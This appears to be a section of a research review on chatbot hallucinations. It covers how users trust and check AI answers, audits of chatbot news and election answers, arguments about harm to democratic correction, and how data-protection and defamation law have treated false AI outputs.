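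People working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to a chatbot solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

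Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but using the chatbot was not necessarily a bad choice. If the chatbot is right in a share q of cases, average accuracy is 71q + 31(1 − q) percent, which exceeds the 46% scored without it once q is above 37.5%. So even a fairly unreliable chatbot would have raised the average score, assuming people used it in the same way. The greater worry is that having a chatbot made participants more confident even when its advice was wrong, because confident people have less reason to check.

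### Doubting, checking and relying

Someone may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, therefore separate three things:

- **Skepticism** is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
- **Verification** is comparing the answer with another source, successfully or not.
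- **Reliance** is letting the answer affect a decision.

The review announced by O'Laughlin's employer, the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), covers 18 studies, mostly of tasks such as searching for products, answering quizzes or seeking medical advice. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined whether people verified answers, and only two examined skepticism. So when a warning reduces reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people checked the answer and found the error or just trusted the chatbot less.

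Liu and colleagues planted plausible errors in a model's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarized articles and planned trips. Those who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over errors but accepted them without successfully checking them.

Good answers do not guarantee good decisions either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people used older models, including GPT-4o, to work through medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Hallucination alone cannot explain so large a gap, so some of the failure must come from how people and models exchanged information.

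### Stated habits and recorded browsing

Yazan and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened. Afterwards, they asked the participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The table compares the browsing records with the participants' explanations.

| Checking | What participants described | Whether they opened websites other than AI tools |
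|---|---|---|
| Always | 33 | 82 (on all six questions) |
| Sometimes | 115 | 54 |
| Never, or did not mention it | 51 | 63 (on no question) |

Most participants said they checked an answer only when something about it made them doubt it, but in the browsing records, most checked everything or nothing. The comparison is rough, because some participants checked with another AI tool and the question was not about how often they checked. Still, participants seem to have overstated how selective they were rather than how diligent.

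The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether participants opened another website to check it. The best predictor of checking was how much participants trusted chatbots in general, and those who trusted them more checked less.

Opening more websites did not make participants more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that many people stopped at the first site that agreed with the chatbot. The researchers had also chosen questions on which sources conflict, such as when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The intended answer was 2009, for France, but many pages give 2000, for Estonia. Checking a birthday or a court case would be much easier.

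People who consulted other AI tools did better overall. But a given person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

### When skepticism helps

Some people were too skeptical. The next table, calculated from the published regression results, shows how the odds of a correct answer changed for participants who scored one standard deviation higher on each measure. A number above 1 means better odds.

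| Measure | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge of AI and chatbots | No clear effect | 1.5 |

Thinking that a question was too hard for the chatbot helped people reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones. Only self-rated knowledge of AI helped people reject wrong answers without clearly making them reject more right ones. People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer.

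*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides the best evidence that the public is cautious. Li and Aral showed nine search results to 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults, and told some of them that AI had written the text. On average, those people trusted the same text less. This result is less secure than the study's others because it was the only one whose significance changed in a robustness check. It also does not show that people can recognize a false answer, because the label lowered trust whether or not the text was true. People who often used generative AI trusted it more.

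### General and specific warnings

Users often ask for remedies that companies already offer. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 20% of participants suggested that chatbots consistently cite sources, and 16% wanted clear warnings.

General warnings have mostly been ineffective. Blanchard and colleagues report a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students who saw the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" used the diagnostic advice no differently from those who saw no notice. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small warning icon did not reduce trust in the false health information. Spearing and colleagues found that a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but specific false claims influenced them as much as they did without the message.

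Bo and colleagues ran an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from pictures. They tested three measures: a disclaimer, highlighting words the model was unsure of, and implying the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but in general none helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the wrong answer or rejecting the right one.

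A warning about AI can also lower people's trust in other sources. In an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, *Echoes of Doubt* by Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found that information about generative AI made online news seem less believable.

Nahar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers were better at telling false answers from true ones when they had a warning or web search results beside the text. Warnings also seem to work better when they are specific. Cabrera and colleagues told people where a system tended to fail, which improved both error detection and reliance in three kinds of task. A warning such as "this tool often gets dosages wrong" plausibly helps more than "this tool can make mistakes" because it directs attention to particular sentences.

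### Expressed uncertainty

Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting, with orange for passages in which the model had low confidence and green for high confidence. Orange alone and orange with green both reduced trust and willingness to share the text, but orange alone reduced them more. People seem to have taken the colors partly as a sign that the whole answer was doubtful, so this kind of highlighting is likely to reduce reliance on true statements as well as false ones.

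Wording has a similar effect. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. Participants answered medical questions and could search the web. According to Yazan and colleagues, searching improved their accuracy, but people with AI help were still less accurate overall than people without it.

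A model's expressed uncertainty has to match its chance of being wrong if it is to reduce reliance on false answers more than on correct ones. Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the language of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, and people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If a model has learned a misleading pattern and confidently gives the same wrong answer every time, wording that matches its confidence would make the error more persuasive.

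### Sources, explanations and a button to check

In Li and Aral's experiment, references made people trust AI search results more, and it made no difference whether the references were real or invented. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which displayed sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers. The two findings are compatible, because Li and Aral measured trust in a text that may have been accurate even when its references were invented. A list of sources can make an answer look reliable to readers who don't open them, but opening them can expose an error. In Li and Aral's experiment, references also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some checking as well as trust.

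The same experiment that found a benefit from sources found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. However, when an explanation had visible inconsistencies, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer. An explanation is more text from the same model, so it helps only if the reader can find a fault in it.

Liao and Sundar added a button that let users check whether evidence supported the chatbot's answer. When clicking was optional, nearly half the participants clicked, and trust in the chatbot fell only among those who did. They may already have been more doubtful, so the fall in their trust does not measure how much the button would help everyone else. The share who clicked does suggest that many people will check an answer if it takes one click, at least in a session with a single answer.

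### Differences from ordinary use

Most of these experiments asked people to judge accuracy or take a test, which probably made them more attentive than someone planning a trip. The experiments also contained far more errors than a typical chatbot now produces. About half of the answers in the studies by Nahar and Yazan were false, and researchers had designed or selected the errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than those that arise naturally. The samples were also unusual. Most people who began Yazan and colleagues' survey left after learning about the browser extension. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, which may have excluded some of the people who relied on it most.

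Low stakes could have the opposite effect, because participants lose little by being wrong. Shaw and Nave partly tested this by varying incentives. This changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. A medical decision has higher stakes than a small payment, but the lawyers who filed invented cases had a great deal to lose and still did not check them.

Yazan and colleagues found no clear sign that participants became suspicious after catching the chatbot in an error. Whether its first answer was right or wrong did not significantly affect how often people agreed with the chatbot or opened other sites. But nobody told the participants when they had been misled, and six questions gave them little time to learn.

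With longer experience, people may start checking answers after discovering an embarrassing error, or stop after checking repeatedly and finding nothing wrong. If one answer in fifty is false, a person who checks every answer will find 49 correct ones for each error, which makes the habit hard to keep up.

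## Why false answers from chatbots concern open societies

Few people can check every answer they read, but one person who finds an error can tell others. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that open societies depend on this kind of correction. False answers from chatbots become a political problem if they make such correction harder.

### Popper on public criticism

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper assumes that everyone makes mistakes, including rulers and experts. He therefore thinks it less important to ask who should rule than how to limit the damage bad rulers can do. In an open society, people can criticize policies and customs, try reforms on a small scale, and remove a government without bloodshed.

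Popper saw science in much the same way. Individual scientists are often biased, but others can repeat their experiments and attack their conclusions. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and arrives at the same theories as our scientists. Popper argued that this would not be real science, because only Crusoe could check the results.

Correction of this kind requires facts that citizens can check and share. Suppose a government says its reform has shortened hospital waiting times. A critic needs the actual waiting times to test this claim, and other voters have to accept those figures before the criticism can change their minds. Voters who then want to remove the government need to know when and how to vote. A chatbot could give a false answer at any of these points.

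### Arguments that chatbots weaken shared knowledge

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call the problem careless speech. The term covers answers to factual questions that an ordinary user would reasonably take as true but that have at least one fault, such as invented facts, one-sided sources, missing context, false references or no sign of uncertainty. It is broader than hallucination, since an answer can be careless speech even if every sentence in it is true. In one example from December 2023, Microsoft's Bing described an indictment of Boris Johnson, a former British prime minister, although he had never been indicted. Bing linked to an article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, and had mixed up the two men.

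Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers design models to be helpful and convincing, and truth is only one aim among several.
2. People tend to attribute understanding to anything that uses language fluently, so they believe the answers.
3. Many errors are so subtle that only an expert would notice them, and checking text takes far more effort than generating it.
4. People repeat and publish the errors, and developers train new models on the results.
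5. Errors therefore accumulate, and it becomes harder to tell whether public statements are true.

There is good evidence for the fourth step, since invented references have already spread through published papers and into Google Scholar. Wachter and colleagues give the example of the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by translating English sentences word by word. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote English with a comic accent. They take this as a sign that errors had passed from Wikipedia into the model, although a person, not a chatbot, had made those errors.

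The fifth step depends on how quickly people correct errors. If *a* new errors appear each year and people remove a share *c* of all existing errors each year, the total levels off at *a*/*c*. With 1,000 new errors a year, it levels off at 2,000 if *c* is 50% and at 20,000 if *c* is 5%. Wachter and colleagues estimate neither rate and acknowledge that the long-term harms are hard to measure. The rate of correction varies, since legal databases have dealt with invented sources much faster than Google Scholar has. Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech.

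Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* that citizens of a democracy need some true beliefs about the world and the political parties, and need to be able to revise their beliefs when they learn something new. A chatbot that gives false answers in convincing language can mislead them and gives them little reason to reconsider. Coeckelbergh concludes that this weakens the knowledge democracy depends on.

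How much false answers from chatbots weaken democracy depends on what democracy is taken to require of citizens. Jürgen Habermas expects them to take part in informed public debate, which requires a lot of shared knowledge. Joseph Schumpeter thinks they need only choose between competing elites, which requires much less. Karl Popper's view is closer to Schumpeter's, because he cared most about the power to dismiss a government. But even to use that power, voters need to know roughly what the government has done.

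Coeckelbergh also fears general confusion, citing Hannah Arendt's view that the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule are people who can no longer tell fact from fiction. He worries, too, that models may keep repeating information that is no longer true. He does not think democracies had solved these problems before chatbots existed, and his paper does not measure how much worse chatbots make them.

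*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) classifies hallucination as misinformation, which it defines as any content that contradicts the best available evidence. This definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. Fact-checkers usually respond to claims made by a person or group, but a hallucination often has no identifiable author or agenda. Shao suggests that people may therefore be less likely to challenge it. Shao also suggests that a fluent, authoritative tone makes hallucinations persuasive, but says that researchers still need to test this.

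### Four possible harms

These arguments involve four different harms, and each requires its own evidence.

| Harm | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| People believe something false | A voter learns the wrong registration deadline | Test what people believe after they use a chatbot |
| People distrust true statements | A voter doubts the correct deadline on an official website | Test whether seeing chatbot errors lowers trust in accurate sources |
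| Many people get the same error | Everyone who asks gets the same wrong deadline | Ask a model the same question many times |
| Nobody answers for the error | No one tells the misled voters about the mistake | Find out who corrects errors and whom the corrections reach |

Researchers know most about the first harm. Experiments have shown that people often accept false answers. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* describes a study in which people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9% after they used a model that gave incorrect information, while their confidence rose from 40% to 76%. To estimate how many false beliefs chatbots cause in public life, researchers would also need to know how many people ask chatbots about politics and how often the answers are wrong.

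### How many people use chatbots for news and voting

Most people do not get news from chatbots, but the number who do is growing. In a global survey by the Reuters Institute, 10% of people used them for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*). In Britain, a survey by the regulator Ofcom found that about one in five adults used AI for news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

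More people are using AI to look up information of any kind. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 38% of people surveyed across nine countries do so weekly, up from 24% in 2025. The 2025 survey covered only six countries, so part of the increase may come from the change in countries.

Fewer people ask chatbots for help with voting. CSIS, an American think tank, cites a survey in which 9% of respondents planned to use them to research the 2026 midterm elections. In a British survey, 4.5% had used one to help choose a party or candidate, and 14.1% were open to doing so. About one in ten Dutch citizens said they were likely to ask a chatbot for voting advice.

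But people also read AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a survey in which 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. These readers may never open the pages that would let them notice an error. The Decoder reports that even among people who use chatbots for news, only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

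### Audits of news answers

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit it carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists reviewed the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

The 45% includes answers with problems other than false information. Library Learning Space reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. These figures cannot be used to calculate a hallucination rate, because they combine invented attributions and details with missing attributions and outdated information, which are not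 hallucinations.

The assistants had improved somewhat since the BBC's test earlier in 2025. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but does not seem to have published a follow-up in 2026. A smaller test from August 2026 gives some idea of how newer chatbots handle recent events, though it covered propaganda rather than ordinary news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The models did "surprisingly well", even though the stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, which left little time to learn about them.

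### Audits of election answers

In early 2024, workshop participants rated more than half of the election answers from five models as inaccurate, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Four groups published audits before the November 2026 US midterms, with very different results.

Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems on news, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics and other news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

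The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories about elections. Its researchers posed as people who sympathized with the theories and kept challenging the chatbots' answers. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

States United, a nonprofit, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search routine questions about registering and voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked similar questions about ten states, in English and Spanish. They tested the free versions of six models, with web search on for the five they queried automatically.

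| Audit | Answers with factual errors | Answers with any fault the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Nearly 36% | 90% |
| Brennan Center | About a third | Half |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, in English | 12%, including outdated facts | 29% |
| States United, early 2026 | 0% | No overall figure |

The figures differ so much partly because the auditors counted different faults. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, has the subheading "The tools are wrong 90% of the time", but the 90% includes answers with a partisan lean and answers that cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Many of the bad citations the Brennan Center found were links to government pages. According to Norden, many of these were real pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so citizens could no longer check them.

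States United's 0% also needs qualification. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors. During the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT still wrote out its answers, so its improvement is more informative, although the second round covered three states instead of six. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time.

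De la Fuente and colleagues used a stricter test, in which an answer failed if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or a required step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark was accurate and complete only 61% of the time, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. GPT-5.5 did badly on hallucination in AA-Omniscience, where it could not search, so a test without search may be a poor predictor of how a model handles questions whose answers are online.

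All six models did worse in Spanish, and the average share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. DeepSeek's model gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers, some of it from the 2024 election. Coeckelbergh feared this problem, though here a more recent source would have fixed it. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.

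Errors about party positions may affect how people vote more directly than errors about procedure. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority described voters to four chatbots and asked which party suited them. More than half the time, the chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first. They did this even for voters whose views matched a different party, in effect attributing those views to the wrong party.

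These audits do not show whether wrong answers kept anyone from voting, because the four American groups collected their data before the midterms and did not follow any voters.

### Distrust, shared errors and missing authors

There is much less evidence on the other three harms. When the EBU published its audit, its media director, Jean Philip De Tender, warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all" (The News International, *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*), but the audit did not test this. The Reuters Institute (2026) found trust in news at its lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015, but a decline over a decade could have many causes. The Canadian experiment by Tulin and colleagues is more relevant because information about generative AI made people doubt online news, but the participants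 had read about AI and had not discovered false answers themselves.

A model is most likely to leave many people with the same mistaken belief when it gives the same false answer every time. Users who compare answers will then only confirm each other's mistake. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language, so their audit can't show how many voters would have received the same wrong answer.

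After President Biden withdrew from the 2024 election, a chatbot on the social network X wrongly told many users that it was too late for Kamala Harris to replace him on the ballot. Tisler and Clapman (2024) point out in *Chatbots spread false information* that the correct answer was not hard to find. Because the error was public, election experts could contradict it.

They could not have done this if the same answer had appeared only in private chats. When a newspaper prints a mistake, any reader can complain, and a correction can reach the same audience. Only the person who asked sees a private answer, and they asked because they did not know. This seems a more serious problem for Popper's account than the lack of a human author, because a company can take responsibility for a machine's errors, but critics cannot respond to statements they never see. Auditors partly make up for this by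 asking chatbots common questions and publishing the answers. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors in private chats get corrected.

### Reasons to think the worry is overstated

People spread false information long before chatbots existed. Špecián (2024) notes in *Machine Advisors* that human experts misremember facts, hide their uncertainty and serve the interests of those who pay them. The audits compared chatbots' answers with the correct ones, not with what voters would otherwise have read or heard. A voter who asks a chatbot instead of checking an official website may end up worse informed, while one who would have relied on a rumor may end up better informed. The effect on the public depends on how many voters of each kind there are, which none of the audits measured.

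Earlier warnings about elections also seem to have been exaggerated. The Atlantic Council (2024) reported that by October 2024, concern about AI-generated disinformation in that year's US election had eased and many propagandists had gone back to simpler methods. Most people may not see the false stories that do circulate. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* cites a study of Twitter in 2016 in which 1% of users received 80% of the exposure to fake news.

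This evidence is only partly reassuring about hallucinations. Propaganda mostly reaches people who follow the accounts that spread it, whereas a chatbot can give a wrong deadline to anyone who asks an ordinary question. Hallucinations may therefore affect the population more evenly. But they are not designed to serve a common political aim, so many of them would not push voters in any particular direction.

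Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In the Brennan Center's tests, every chatbot rejected every conspiracy theory, even under repeated pressure. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly found that no model endorsed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in experiments that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Chatbots this persuasive could also do harm when they are wrong, and about a third of the answers in the Brennan Center's tests contained a factual error even though they rejected the conspiracy theory.

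Špecián goes further and argues that language models could replace human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies. Experts are scarce, expensive and often hard for outsiders to understand. A model is available to every representative at any time, can explain technical terms, and has no career to protect. Špecián thinks hallucinations are a smaller danger than the imposing of developers' values through models. Representatives would still debate the advice, which should expose many errors, and voting should cancel out random errors that remain.

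The last part of this argument works only if representatives make different mistakes. Suppose 101 of them vote on a factual question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead follow one model that is right 60% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Even if only 17 follow the same wrong answer and the other 84 decide independently, the majority is about as likely to be wrong as right.

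Špecián recognizes that models could have flaws that existing procedures do not catch, and suggests consulting several models trained on different data and having them criticize each other. This should expose arbitrary inventions more reliably than popular misconceptions, which all the models may have learned. The proposal is limited to assemblies of elected representatives with time to debate, whom Špecián expects to be harder to manipulate than voters in a general election. Nobody has tested the proposal against human advisers in a real assembly.

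## How law and regulators treat inaccurate outputs

Most laws against false statements protect particular people, such as those whose reputations suffer or customers who lose money. The legal consequences of a chatbot's false answer therefore depend less on how wrong it is than on whom it harms. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing cases invented by chatbots they used, but the companies that build or run chatbots face different rules, which courts and regulators have only begun to apply.

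### Accuracy in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies that handle personal data about people in the European Union. Article 5(1)(d) requires the data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

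Lawmakers wrote this rule with records in mind. A company can correct a wrong birthday in a database by changing one entry, but a language model has no separate entry to change. In April 2024, the privacy campaign group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts. noyb objects that the false date remains in the system, and that the GDPR covers a company's internal data as much as the data it shares. This objection is stronger when the model has learned a wrong date than when it makes one up while answering. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, it probably had not stored three errors that could be deleted, and blocking those dates would not have stopped it from making up another.

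noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, is about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. The number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and it has stopped telling this story. noyb argues that Holmen still cannot be sure the false information is gone from the model.

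Some invented stories may fall outside the GDPR. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether a hallucination counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's account of Holmen should count as personal data, since it mixed real details with the invented crime and presented both as fact.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In May 2024 a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, found that such measures help users avoid misinterpreting the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce presented this only as a common position while national investigations continued, according to The Star's *EU data protection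 board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024).

Those investigations have led to only one final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator imposed in November 2024, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements. Even if the fine had survived, it would have given other companies little guidance on false answers, because the regulator's main findings concerned the legal basis for using personal data, information for users, a data breach and age checks.

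Part of the delay comes from a rule that gives one national regulator the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimization, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

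Regulators can get a company to change its product without imposing a fine. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training. Guaranteeing true answers would be much harder than adding these measures.

### Defamation in American courts

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. In the United States, a private person usually has to show that the speaker was negligent. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why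 the law does not protect a company from liability for text its own AI generates.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, was an early test. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued, and OpenAI won without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, sets out the court's three grounds, each of which would have been enough:

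- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output as stating actual facts about Walters.
- Walters did not show that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice.
- He could not show any damages that the law would compensate.

The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. The only person who saw the accusation knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings, and found out that the claim was false before acting on it. Another case could end differently if readers believed the answer. The court also gave the warnings a lot of weight, but general warnings have mostly been ineffective in experiments, so courts have reason to ask for evidence that a warning works.

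Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google over statements their AI tools made about him. Meta's chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He and Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on that claim. In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 statements its AI tools had made since August, including that he had a criminal record and had sexually assaulted several women. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 Google lost its attempt to have the case dismissed.

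In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) did not find that Google had defamed anyone. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could win. Google had also accepted, for its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory.

Starbuck took two of his allegations from the chatbot's own output. They are that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with. Google pointed out that Starbuck wants the court to believe the chatbot on these points while calling it unreliable on everything else. Adams replied that the chatbot could be right. Adams's reply may be correct under Delaware's rules, but both statements are probably hallucinations. A language model can generate a plausible number of users without access to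 any record of them, and its training does not give it a reliable account of its makers' motives.

Starbuck's letters to Google are more promising evidence. Google's legal department received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements, whereas in Walters's case nobody had shown that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false output. If Starbuck can prove that the responsible people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing, he may be able to show actual malice. However, the letters' contents are not yet in evidence, and a company warned about one invented crime cannot predict from that warning which crime its model will invent next.

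Another suit against Google has a clearer claim to damages. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers of Wolf River Electric canceled contracts in late 2024. According to the complaint, they had seen claims through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025.

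In England, as Tedone explains, a defamation claimant must show that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. This is difficult if a chatbot gives different answers to different people and nobody knows how many saw the false one.

### The Munich ruling

German courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible. For two decades they treated search engines as intermediaries that had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. But on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, the AI summaries above Google's search results.

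Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) describes the court's reasoning. Google's system had written the answer in its own words, arranged it under its own headings, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first article it cited did not mention the publishers. If the law treated such claims like search results, the victims would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

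The court also found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Researchers use the same comparison to test whether summaries are faithful to their sources, and it is easier than investigating the publishers' business. The overview was false, and it would also have failed this test because its sources did not support it.

Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can open the links. The Munich court rejected this defense because the overview was complete in itself and carried no warning, so users had little reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to verify every overview. The Georgia court, by contrast, relied on warnings, though Riehl was an experienced user who had seen several of them, while the Munich court had a casual reader in mind.

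Google also had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, but could not. The publishers lost on two points. A claim that they worked with a debt collection agency was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and another statement they complained of did not appear in the overviews. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction.

The ruling is preliminary. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Google repeated in its public response that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

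Other German courts have reached related conclusions. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication and a ruling from Hamm under unfair-competition law, which the parties may take to the Federal Court of Justice, and calls this convergence. A Frankfurt court also accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case in September 2025 because the overview was not false. Lower courts remain free to disagree until the Federal Court of Justice decides.

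### A company's promises to its customers

A business can also be liable to a customer who relies on false information from its chatbot. In the best-known case, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger seeking a bereavement fare that he could apply for a refund after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on to their loss. It awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

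Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for the passenger to have checked one page of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) uses the case as an example of hallucination, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the error may have come from an ordinary script with an outdated answer.

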